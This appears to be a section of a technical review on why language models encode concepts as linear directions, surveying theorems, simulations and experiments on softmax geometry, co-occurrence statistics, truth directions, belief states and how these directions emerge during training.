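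Jiang and colleagues' first theorem covers contexts that leave a concept undetermined, such as whether the next word is female or male. If all concepts are independent, the odds of "queen" over "king" in such a context equal the overall odds of female over male, and so do the odds of "woman" over "man". The theorem states that once the model has learned these odds, all difference vectors for the concept are parallel within the subspace spanned by the vectors of these contexts.

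This theorem may not explain the component that responds to evidence about gender. If both genders are equally likely in every context that leaves gender open, the log-odds in those contexts are zero, so the difference vectors have no component in that subspace. The component that responds to evidence must then lie outside it, where the theorem doesn't apply.

Concepts in real text also depend on one another. Jiang and colleagues prove, under a similar condition, that if a concept depends directly on k others, its difference vectors lie in a subspace of at most 2^k dimensions. If gender depended directly on occupation, age and century, its difference vectors could span eight dimensions instead of one.

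### The pull toward the maximum margin

The second part of the theory covers contexts that settle the concept. After "She became the new", the simplified text never continues with "king". A softmax can't give a token a probability of exactly zero, so however far the score of "king" falls below that of "queen", widening the gap reduces the error a little more. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of training in a simplified loss:

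L = Σ_c [exp(−Δ_c · f₁) + exp(Δ_c · f₀)]

Δ_c is the difference vector for one pair of tokens, such as w_queen − w_king. f₁ is the vector for the context that determines that the concept is present, and f₀ is the vector for the context that determines that it is absent. Reducing the loss requires every Δ_c to have a positive dot product with f₁ and a negative one with f₀.

Many directions satisfy this, but earlier work had shown that gradient descent on such a loss approaches the maximum-margin solution, which separates the two contexts by the widest gap. Researchers call such a preference among equally good solutions an implicit bias. With f₁ and f₀ held fixed, every pair of tokens has the same maximum-margin solution, so all the difference vectors approach the same direction.

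Suppose f₁ = (1, 2) and f₀ = (−1, 2). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), along the only coordinate in which the two contexts differ. Let the difference vector for "queen" and "king" start at (0, 1) and the one for "woman" and "man" start in the opposite direction, at (0, −1). Small gradient steps increase the first coordinate of both vectors and move the second toward zero. When the first coordinate reaches 1.3, the vectors are about (1.3, 0.01) and (1.3, −0.01), less than one degree apart.

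The token differences also align with f₁ − f₀ when gradient descent trains the context vectors too, provided that all vectors start out perpendicular, the two context vectors start with equal length, and the token differences start with equal length. The direction for reading the concept from the last layer would then be the same as the direction for changing it. Perpendicular starting points are fairly realistic, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

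The other assumptions are stronger. Every combination of concepts must have its own token, and every token must determine all its concepts, but a real token such as "bank" can mean a riverside or a business. The simplified loss includes only tokens that are impossible in a context and leaves out how often the possible ones occur. The vector for each context can also take any value, while a transformer has to compute it from the words.

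### Simulations and LLaMA-2

To see whether the alignment survives without the simplified loss, Jiang and colleagues trained small models on artificial data with the ordinary prediction loss. They generated random networks of dependent concepts, hid some of the values and had the model predict the complete combination. These are the average cosines between difference vectors for the same concept:

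| Concepts | Training data | Between token differences | Between context differences | Token with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Complete | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 | At most 50 patterns of hidden values | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 | Some concept combinations missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 | Some concept combinations missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The alignment appeared even though the concepts were not independent, so it doesn't require the conditions of the first theorem. But it weakened when some combinations never occurred, and some surely never occur in English. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger models may not have trained for long enough, or that the missing combinations may have added new zero probabilities that pull the vectors in other directions.

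They then checked whether token and context differences matched in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They first compared the same book passages in two languages. The average difference between the final activations aligned better with word-pair directions for related language concepts than with those for unrelated concepts. They also used Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two and require some knowledge of the world to interpret. The difference between the two final activations had an average cosine of 0.042 with the difference between the changed words' vectors, compared with 0.011 for mismatched pairs.

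These results have the predicted sign, but 0.042 is far below the 0.98 found in the simulations. Two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so 0.042 is better than chance but still weak. Jiang and colleagues point to the complexity of natural language and to concepts that need more than one dimension. The LLaMA-2 results are some evidence that the mechanism operates in real models, but they don't show how much of the linear structure it explains.

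*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for concepts with any number of values. According to its analysis, next-token training makes the activation approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of each concept's values given the context. For a yes-or-no concept, this suggests that the activation shifts along a direction roughly in proportion to the change in the log-odds that the concept is present. Going from 50% to 90% certainty would shift the activation about as far as going from 90% to 98.8%, since each step adds about 2.2 to the log-odds. Researchers could test this with texts that reveal a fact gradually.

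### Which words can follow which contexts

The impossible tokens that drive the alignment in Jiang and colleagues' model also play the main part in a theory that doesn't assume any hidden concepts. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, start from a table that records which tokens follow which contexts in the training text. They let the model choose its context vectors freely and show that, after very long training, the table of scores has two parts:

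scores ≈ L_in + R · L_mm

L_in sets the relative probabilities of the tokens that follow a context, and L_mm separates those tokens from the ones that never follow it. L_mm depends only on which tokens can follow, not on how often they do. The factor R keeps growing during training, so L_mm comes to dominate. The representations of two contexts with the same set of possible next tokens then end up pointing in the same direction, even if "dog" follows one context nine times in ten and the other only once in ten.

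Zhao and colleagues checked this by training a four-layer transformer on a simplified version of TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories. The simplified data had 104 distinct tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, and they trained the model until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the minimum. The cosines between the model's context vectors closely resembled the pattern they had calculated from the data alone.

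Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, ask what this has to do with meaning. They write a 1 in the table if a token can follow a context and a 0 if it can't, then subtract each context's average. A singular value decomposition splits the resulting matrix into components:

S̃ = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each component has a strength σ_k, a list u_k with one score for every word, and a list v_k with one score for every context. The matrix approximates L_mm up to scale, so after long training each component corresponds to a direction along which the word vectors vary in proportion to the words' scores in u_k.

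Suppose the vocabulary is "dog", "trout", "tulip" and "oak". "The organism that hunts is" can continue with either animal, "The organism that grows roots is" can continue with either plant, and each word also has one context that allows only that word. The strongest component, with σ = 1.73, gives both animals a score of 0.5 and both plants −0.5, so the concept of an animal gets a direction although nobody labelled it. The remaining two components both have σ = 1. They can be written as contrasts between "dog" and "trout" and between "tulip" and "oak". But because they are equally strong, we can also mix them to get a component that groups "dog" with "tulip" against "trout" and "oak", which has no obvious meaning.

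Zhao and Thrampoulidis found the same problem with real text. In data from TinyStories and Wikipedia, with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts, single components generally didn't correspond to anything recognizable. Recognizable groups, such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months, appeared when they combined the signs of the top five to seven components. A concept like "past tense" would then occupy a region defined by several directions, which is weaker support for the linear representation hypothesis than the animal example suggests. Most of the groups in these small datasets were grammatical, though the word vectors of GPT-2 gave more varied ones.

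The theory also predicts that a model minimizing squared error from small initial weights learns component k after a time proportional to 1/σ_k, so it learns components with larger σ_k first. In the example with four words, it would learn the difference between animals and plants in 58% of the time it needs for the finer distinctions. A two-layer transformer trained on sentences about organisms learned in this order. It could distinguish animals from plants after 20 passes through the data, but learned categories such as "lives in water" only between passes 40 and 200.

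Real language models are far from meeting the conditions of these proofs. The proofs require at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary, but the largest version of GPT-2 has 1,600 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The proofs also assume training to the limit. Most long contexts in a large collection of text occur only once, so the table would list a single possible next token for each, and a model that fitted the table perfectly would have memorized its training text.

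### Properties shared by all models with the same predictions

Different research groups find similar directions in separately trained models, and a theory of where these directions come from should explain this. Marconato and colleagues ask which linear properties two models must share if they assign the same probability to every next token in every context. They make no assumptions about hidden concepts or training.

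The final activation of a model can contain information that has no effect on its predictions. For instance, if every row of the unembedding matrix has the same third entry, the third coordinate of the activation cancels out of all the log-odds. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when the parts of their vectors that affect predictions are related by an invertible linear map. The two models may have different numbers of dimensions.

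A linear map turns parallel vectors into parallel vectors. So if the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest" in the effective part of one model, the same is true in every model with the same predictions. Under similar conditions, some kinds of linear probes carry over too. For example, if a linear formula applied to one model's activation at the end of a text predicts how the model would answer the appended question "Is the text written in English?", every model with the same predictions has such a formula. Angles don't carry over, which is why Park and colleagues needed a special inner product to make independent concepts perpendicular.

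There is no such guarantee outside the effective part. Let x be the first coordinate of the activation, and suppose one model stores x² in a third coordinate that has no effect on predictions, while another stores 0 there. A linear probe can detect extreme values of x in the first model but not in the second, although their outputs are identical. A probe's success on the last layer may therefore depend on information that one model happens to store but doesn't use for its predictions.

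This theorem explains why a linear property found in one model would recur in others, but not why the first model had it. It also requires the models to make identical predictions, and real models' predictions are only close to identical. Two models trained on the same text would make identical predictions if both matched the distribution of that text perfectly, but they can't, because the softmax gives every sequence a positive probability and many sequences never occur. Marconato and colleagues add that researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the full activation space, where their theorem doesn't require any. Something else, such as the architecture or the training procedure, must restrict which models we get.

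### What accurate prediction guarantees for a probe

The results so far concern differences between tokens, but someone who trains a probe wants to know whether it will work for a class such as place names. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, derives a guarantee from the accuracy of the model's predictions.

The derivation extends the log-odds argument from single tokens to groups. In "She travelled to", many place names are plausible, and their combined probability is evidence that the next word is a place. If all n tokens in a class had the same vector E, their combined probability would be n · exp(E · h) / Z. For two classes, A and B, Z cancels again:

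log [P(A) / P(B)] = (E_A − E_B) · h + log(n_A / n_B)

A linear probe on the final activation could then separate the classes. The tokens in a real class have different vectors, so the result is only approximate, and it gets worse the further apart those vectors are.

Wang therefore first proves that tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The proof measures how different the contexts of two tokens are by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. This distance matches an increasing function of the distance between the token vectors, up to constants and an error of at most

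√(ε / p)

where ε is the model's average prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. The error term makes the bound useless for rare tokens. If ε is 0.01 and a token makes up one in 10,000 of all tokens, the error term is 10, although the distance itself can't exceed 1.

The theorem about probes then limits how many more mistakes a trained probe makes than the best possible classifier working from the same context:

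excess error ≤ C · (a/n + 2ε/ρ + D⁴B⁴/16 + c·δ)^r

The exponent r lies between 0.5 and 1, and C, a and c are constants. The first term comes from having only n labelled examples, and it is the only term that more labelled examples reduce. The second depends on the model's prediction error and on the smallest total evidence ρ that a context provides. In the third, D is the largest distance between the vectors of two tokens in the same class, and B is the largest length of an activation. The last term, δ, measures how badly the labels fit the evidence from likely next words.

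This means that a probe for a concept such as sadness should work if sad contexts make a recognizable group of words likely and those words occur in similar contexts. But the numerical guarantee is very weak. The product D · B limits how much the scores of two words in the same class can differ. If it exceeds 2, the third term exceeds 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. A score difference of 2 makes one word about seven times as likely as the other, and "tears" is almost certainly more than seven times as likely as "grief" after "burst into".

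Wang illustrates the theory with a small simulation of 48 tokens in 16 groups of synonyms. The distances between the groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts. The lowest prediction error of any model in the simulation was 0.074, which gives an error term of about 1.9 for a token of average frequency. The vectors were thus much better organized than the theorem could guarantee. The mechanism may well be right despite the loose bounds, but Wang leaves tests on large language models to future work.

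### Layers before the last

As Lee and colleagues note, the softmax formula applies by construction only to the activation immediately before the unembedding matrix. Most of the probes and steering vectors in this field use earlier layers. If we write F for everything that the remaining layers do to an activation h_l, the log-odds become

log [P(i) / P(j)] = (w_i − w_j) · F(h_l)

If F were a matrix J, this would equal [Jᵀ(w_i − w_j)] · h_l. Parallel differences at the output would then correspond to parallel directions at layer l, and the theorems would carry over. The Jacobian lens relies on such a linear approximation, and its swaps succeed, which suggests that the approximation is good enough for some purposes.

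But F contains many nonlinear steps. Suppose it multiplies two coordinates of h_l. A network would have to do this to compute the colour of an Othello disc from its owner and the player to move. The last layer can then represent the product perfectly along one direction, even though no linear probe can read it at layer l. The theorems about the last layer are therefore compatible with a concept being linearly readable at layer l or not.

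Wang's paper considers a model that applies the same block repeatedly. It proves that, under certain conditions, each application shrinks the distance between the activation and an ideal final activation by a constant factor. In the simulation, the squared distance shrank by a factor of 3.9 between the first and the eighth application. If large models worked like this, an activation two-thirds of the way through would be a rougher version of the last one. That doesn't fit the arithmetic example in Claude Opus 4.5, where the middle layers represented intermediate results instead of the answer.

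The late middle layers also contain information that isn't needed to predict the next token. The final activation at a token determines only that prediction, but later positions can use attention to read the token's activations in earlier layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, emotion readings at the colon after "Assistant" correlated with readings over the next 20 tokens. The log-odds argument explains why the model would represent the first of those tokens linearly at the colon, but not why it would represent the tone of the other 19 that way.

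The architecture may also favour directions, because attention layers and MLPs both begin by applying a linear map to the residual stream, which makes it easy for them to pick out information that lies along a direction. This could happen in every layer, but it would not depend on the training objective, and none of these theorems includes it.

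## How patterns in text give rise to directions

Unlike most of the theorems about the last layer, a second group of explanations starts from patterns in the text. Words with a common attribute tend to appear near the same other words, and the wording of a passage often depends on something the passage never states, such as whether its author is reliable. A model has to learn both kinds of pattern to predict text well, and in simple cases we can calculate which directions result.

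### Word vectors from co-occurrence

The simplest regularities are counts of which words appear near each other. Let P(i) be the share of word i in the text, and P(i, j) the probability that words i and j appear together within a short window. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares this with what we would expect if the words were unrelated:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

If "ski" and "December" appear together four times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is log 4 ≈ 1.39.

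Word-embedding models, which give each word a single fixed vector, learn only from such counts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result that these models learn the top components of a matrix close to the PMI:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

For "ski" and "December", M is 1.2. For two words that never appear together, it is −2, while the PMI would be minus infinity. If φ_1, φ_2, … are the eigenvectors of M and λ_1, λ_2, … their eigenvalues, the vector for word i is, up to a rotation,

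w_i = (√|λ_1| φ_1(i), √|λ_2| φ_2(i), …)

If the eigenvalues are positive and the vectors have enough dimensions, the dot product of two word vectors equals their entry in M. With fewer dimensions, the model keeps only the components with the largest eigenvalues. These components tend to be patterns that many words share.

### Analogies from independent attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the "king" and "queen" arithmetic from these counts. They describe each word by a list of attributes α_k, each either +1 or −1, and assume that every attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, sharing attribute k multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by 1 + s_k, and differing in it multiplies their co-occurrence by 1 − s_k. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

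PMI(i, j) = constant + Σ_k γ_k α_k(i) α_k(j), where γ_k = ½ log [(1 + s_k) / (1 − s_k)]

Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors with coordinates √γ_k α_k, so every attribute has its own direction. For example, if s is 0.5 for gender and 0.8 for royalty, the coordinates are ±0.74 for gender and ±1.05 for royalty. "King" is at (−0.74, 1.05), "queen" at (0.74, 1.05), "man" at (−0.74, −1.05) and "woman" at (0.74, −1.05). The steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are both (1.48, 0).

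Without the logarithm, multiplying out the two factors leaves a term that contains both attributes, which adds a coordinate for the product of gender and royalty. This coordinate is positive for "queen" and "man" and negative for "king" and "woman". It rises from "king" to "queen" but falls from "man" to "woman", so the two steps are no longer parallel. On Wikipedia text, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors computed from the logarithm solved analogies better than those computed from the raw ratios.

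The result doesn't require a word for every combination of attributes, and in a real language most combinations don't have one. In a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies still worked very well after the researchers randomly removed 85% of the words and added noise to the counts. The theory doesn't cover words with several meanings or attributes that form hierarchies.

The theory also explains a surprising finding from 2020, that analogies still work even if no sentence in the training text contains both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". Korchinski and colleagues set the co-occurrence counts of such pairs to zero in the Wikipedia data, and accuracy hardly fell. The gender direction depends on how "king" and "queen" co-occur with thousands of other words, such as "he" and "actress", so removing one entry per pair barely changes it.

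### Circles and dates from distance

The months are not combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Karkada and colleagues assume instead that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, which fits the Wikipedia counts well. The consequence is easiest to see with four seasons. Suppose the PMI is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. If we place the seasons 90 degrees apart, these values are the cosines of the angles between them, and

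cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b

The right-hand side is the dot product of (cos a, sin a) and (cos b, sin b). Putting winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1) therefore reproduces the table exactly, and the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

Any table that depends only on the distance around a cycle is a constant plus a sum of cosines that repeat once a year, twice a year, and so on. Each cosine adds a circle in its own plane. If co-occurrence declines exponentially with distance, the radius of the nth circle is proportional to

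1 / √(1 + π²n²σ²)

where σ is the time, in half-years, over which the decline takes place. With σ = 1, the second circle is about half as large as the first and the third about a third as large. This is why the first two components show a plain circle and the later ones add ripples.

Historical years don't wrap around, so the same assumption gives an open curve, again made of waves. A linear probe can read the date from such a curve by adding up waves with suitable weights. For example, for dates x between −1 and 1,

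x = (2/π) [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

and the first three terms already account for 83% of the variance. Karkada and colleagues show that the probe's squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/r for dates and 1/√r for places on a map, where r is the number of components the probe can use. The accurate linear probes for dates and places in Llama-2 are therefore no evidence that the model has a single straight axis for time or latitude.

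Karkada and colleagues tested what the circle of months depends on by blanking every entry that pairs two months in a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words, which imitates deleting all sentences that mention two months. The 1,000-dimensional vectors built from this table still formed a circle with the months in the right order. (The plot leaves out May, which is also a common verb.) Vectors with one dimension for every word would have reproduced the blanks, but vectors with 1,000 dimensions mainly capture patterns that involve many words, so the months get their positions from words like "ski" and "beach", which are associated with particular times of year. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

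We can think of the time of year, t, as a hidden variable that affects all these words. Suppose word i is most common at time t_i and its frequency varies as

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g is the same symmetric curve for every word. If t is the only thing that connects two words, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on t_i − t_j. The assumption about distance then follows from the hidden variable.

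These proofs concern word embeddings, but the predicted curves also closely match a large language model's activations for months and years. For the US states, the main components of the model's activations vary slowly across the map, as the theory predicts. Language models therefore probably pick up the same statistics, although matching shapes can't show that the statistics caused them.

### Why tracking truth lowers the prediction error

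A text's reliability is another hidden variable. If an article claims that the moon landing was a hoax, its next claim is more likely to be false too, so a model that represents reliability can predict that claim better. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that truth directions arise in this way. To show that falsehoods cluster, they use labels for events in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had marked 2.1% of the events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because labels of this kind record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an event that an article correctly denies is also marked false.

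The researchers then designed a task in which two statements are linked only by whether they are true. Each example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, such as "France", "Paris", "Churchill", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes (y and y′) are correct; otherwise, both are random. A model that has memorized the facts can use the first pair to predict whether the second attribute will be correct.

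Suppose there are 512 attributes and ρ is 0.5. A model that ignores the first pair can do no better than give the correct attribute a probability of just over 0.5 and divide the rest evenly, which costs 5.5 bits per prediction on average. A model that knows which kind of example it is reading pays nothing when the attributes are correct and log₂ 512 = 9 bits when they are random, or 4.5 bits on average. As the number of attributes grows, the saving approaches the entropy of the truth bit:

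H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit if half the examples are true, about 0.08 bits if 99% are true, and about 0.01 bits if 99.9% are true.

In the main experiment, 99% of the examples were true. A one-layer transformer memorized the facts within 1,000 batches and then gave the memorized answer with near certainty, even after a false first pair. A linear probe could separate true contexts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or about a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the memorized answer after false pairs, which suggests that it used the new information. The truth code took longer to appear with 99.9% true examples and never appeared with only true examples, as we would expect if the model learns the code because it reduces prediction loss. Small transformers trained on pairs of ordinary sentences, either both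 true or both false, also memorized first and developed a linear truth code later.

In this one-layer model, truth becomes linear through normalization, the step that rescales each vector to a standard length. A simplified version with two facts shows how. Let the first coordinate be a constant 1, and let the other two stand for "Paris" and "Rome". The layer adds 1 to the coordinate of the city it remembers for the country and subtracts 1 from that of the city it reads:

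| Text | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Italy, Rome | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| France, Rome | (1, 1, −1) | (0.58, 0.58, −0.58) |
| Italy, Paris | (1, −1, 1) | (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |

Before normalization, the true texts lie halfway between the two false ones, so no linear probe can separate them. Afterwards, the first coordinate is 1 for true texts and 0.58 for false ones. Normalization also makes the model more confident about the next answer after true texts, because their vectors are shorter and rescaling enlarges the part that encodes its prediction.

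Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect large models to work in exactly this way. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public training snapshots, they found that the separation builds up gradually over many layers, with no sign that normalization creates it.

Two other predictions held in Llama 3 8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the right answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding three times the mean difference between true and false statements at layer 11 of 32 tended to raise this probability, even after false sentences. But the earlier sentences were also about languages, so the model may have responded only to the mismatch between names and languages in this text. Testing it with false sentences about another topic would show whether it responds to falsehood in general.

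### Belief states

In the four-token task, the hidden variable keeps its value throughout each example. In most texts, hidden variables change, as when a story turns from calm to dangerous. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, study this case with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and produce a token at each step. A reader who knows the process but sees only the tokens can keep a belief state, meaning a probability for each hidden state. If η is this list of probabilities, and T_x contains the probability of producing token x while moving from one state to another, the belief after reading x is

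η′ = η T_x / (sum of the entries of η T_x)

One of their processes repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit forever. A reader who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. After a 1, there is a 2/3 chance that it was the fixed 1, so the random digit comes next, and a 1/3 chance that it was the random digit, so the fixed 0 comes next. If the next digit is a 0, the one after it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

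At this point, the next token is as uncertain as it was at the start, but the two belief states give different probabilities for later tokens. If the next token is another 0, the one after it must be a 1. At the start, a first 0 would be followed by a 1 with probability only 2/3. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this difference and predict later tokens less accurately.

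Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on processes with hidden states and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct belief states. For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the map recovered this fractal from the last layer. When they fitted the map to shuffled pairs of texts and beliefs, it sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure doesn't produce the fractal by itself.

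Another process produces two random digits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, and many of them lead to the same next-token prediction. The activations of all layers together represented these beliefs well, but no single layer did. Distances between the represented beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the differences between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

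These experiments extend the argument from the next token to everything a text implies about what will follow it. However, accurate prediction doesn't require a linear code. According to Shai and colleagues, a hand-built transformer solves the 36-belief task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Something in training must therefore favor the linear code found in the trained models. The study didn't test whether the models use these representations.

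Belief-state geometry also conflicts with the previous section's analysis of log-probabilities. In that analysis, an activation moves about as far when certainty rises from 50% to 90% as when it rises from 90% to 98.8%. If activations are instead linear in the probability itself, the first step should be about 4.5 times as long as the second.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved the experiment closer to real language. Jerpelea generated 400,000 short documents with Gemma-2-2B while steering it along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions at a time. The directions were arranged on an imaginary ring, and at each token the steering had a 5% chance of switching to one of the two neighbouring directions. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A linear probe on its activations identified the active direction for 58% of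 tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76% for an ideal reader who knows Gemma's exact probabilities.

The average activations for the eight states also formed a ring. The true order fitted best of all 2,520 possible orders, although the ring's plane explained only 38% of the variance between the averages, and the ring wasn't visible in the two main components. Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch for this test, because traces of a neighbouring state in the activations could otherwise have produced a ring. In a second transformer, trained on text that switched to any of the other seven directions with equal probability, the true order fitted no better than most others. The two sets of documents differed only in which states could follow each other. This is good evidence that such patterns can shape how a model arranges concepts, as Karkada and colleagues propose,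 though the models were small.

The evidence from large pretrained models is less clear. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches these models for the triangles and higher-dimensional counterparts that belief states should form. But it notes that several autoencoder features can also produce such a shape just by covering different parts of one variable. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that language models' beliefs can lie on strongly curved surfaces, and concludes that purely linear directions often describe them inadequately.

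### When directions appear during training

If regularities in text produce directions, the directions should appear as the model learns those regularities. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in Pythia-6.9B by giving it groups of factual statements in which the context was either entirely true or entirely false. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, how well a linear probe recognized a true context, and how much more uncertain the model was after a false one:

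| Training step | Facts completed | Probe AUROC | Added uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 | 0.217 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

Memorization was fastest early on, but the truth code began to form before memorization was complete. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because a large model keeps encountering new facts.

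Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied what causes directions to form. They followed 12 concepts through 19 snapshots of two smaller Pythia models and measured how closely each concept's subspace aligned with the directions in which changing the activation would most affect the prediction loss. This alignment generally first peaked at or before the point where probe accuracy rose fastest. We would expect this order if training to reduce prediction loss creates the directions. For some concepts, the alignment stayed high or peaked again later, so learning may continue after a probe already works.

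For facts such as the capital of France, the number of training examples seems to matter more than their timing. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tests whether a linear formula can turn a model's representation of a country into that of its capital, and does the same for other relations. Such formulas consistently worked once the two names had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. When these examples occurred during training made no difference. The relations compared also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that frequency is the cause.

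Steering may start to work later in training than reading. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) added a direction for anger to training snapshots of CrystalCoder to make their output angrier. This had little effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply, though the model could express anger before then when prompted. Fear also became steerable comparatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and gave weaker results.

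These dates depend on the method. She and colleagues used the first principal component, which can miss a concept that another formula would detect. They also multiplied every vector by 40, so the relative strength of the steering changes if activations grow or shrink during training. Repeating the test with mean differences and with steering strength scaled to activation size would show how much of the delay comes from these choices.

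Most models then go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth directions from the two versions were very similar, and each direction could steer the other version. The refusal directions differed, and the one from the base model had little effect in the post-trained model, although the one from the post-trained model worked in the base model.

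This fits the idea that directions reflect the training data, because tracking truth often helps a model predict ordinary text, but such text contains few examples of an assistant refusing requests. However, the base model responded to the finished model's refusal direction, so post-training probably built on something already present in the base model.

### Explanations for the middle layers

Co-occurrence explains the directions in the input word vectors, and the softmax formula explains those in the last layer, but the layers in between still need an explanation. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity worked best in the middle layers and got worse toward the end. If linear structure existed only because the output layer requires it, we would expect it to be clearest in the final layers.

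Some of the structure may come from the input embeddings, because directions in them can survive as later layers add to the residual stream. Hollowell found that the input embeddings of Gemma 2 already contain much of the arrangement of emotions by pleasantness. Later layers can also refine the structure. Karkada and colleagues report that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months form a better circle as they pass through the network.

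Addition can't fully explain this. If the residual stream only carried directions forward, they would stay the same from layer to layer, but in Apertus-8B the direction for pleasantness changed with depth. The truth of a sentence also isn't present in any single word vector, so a later layer has to compute it, and addition doesn't guarantee that the result will be linear.

The need to predict later tokens helps explain why so much information is in the middle layers. Later positions can still use it there, while the last layer can discard it. Shai and colleagues cite earlier work in which tokens far in the future were easiest to predict from intermediate layers. In the process with 36 belief states, the last layer had lost some distinctions between them. But the beliefs were spread over several layers, so a probe on any one layer would have missed part of what the model represented. This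 argument doesn't show that the information is represented linearly.

One reason models store information as directions is that every block reads the residual stream through a linear map. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a more complicated code might take several layers to decode. In the Othello model, for example, storing a disc's owner means later blocks don't have to work it out from the colour and the player to move. Training should therefore favour a direction when several later blocks need the same information.

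The evidence for this is indirect. The trained transformers in Shai and colleagues' study learned linear codes, although the hand-built one worked without them, which fits a preference for codes that are easy to read. Networks can depart from this preference when space is limited, as the small recurrent networks did when they stored symbols in layers along the same direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* assumes that features are linear in the middle layers and doesn't explain why. It leaves open whether later layers could also read some nonlinear codes linearly.

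A more direct test would be to train two transformers that differ only in how their blocks read the residual stream. The first would use the usual matrices, and the second would apply a fixed nonlinear function before the matrices. If linear reading produces directions, linear probes on the second model should work well on the function's output but poorly on its input.
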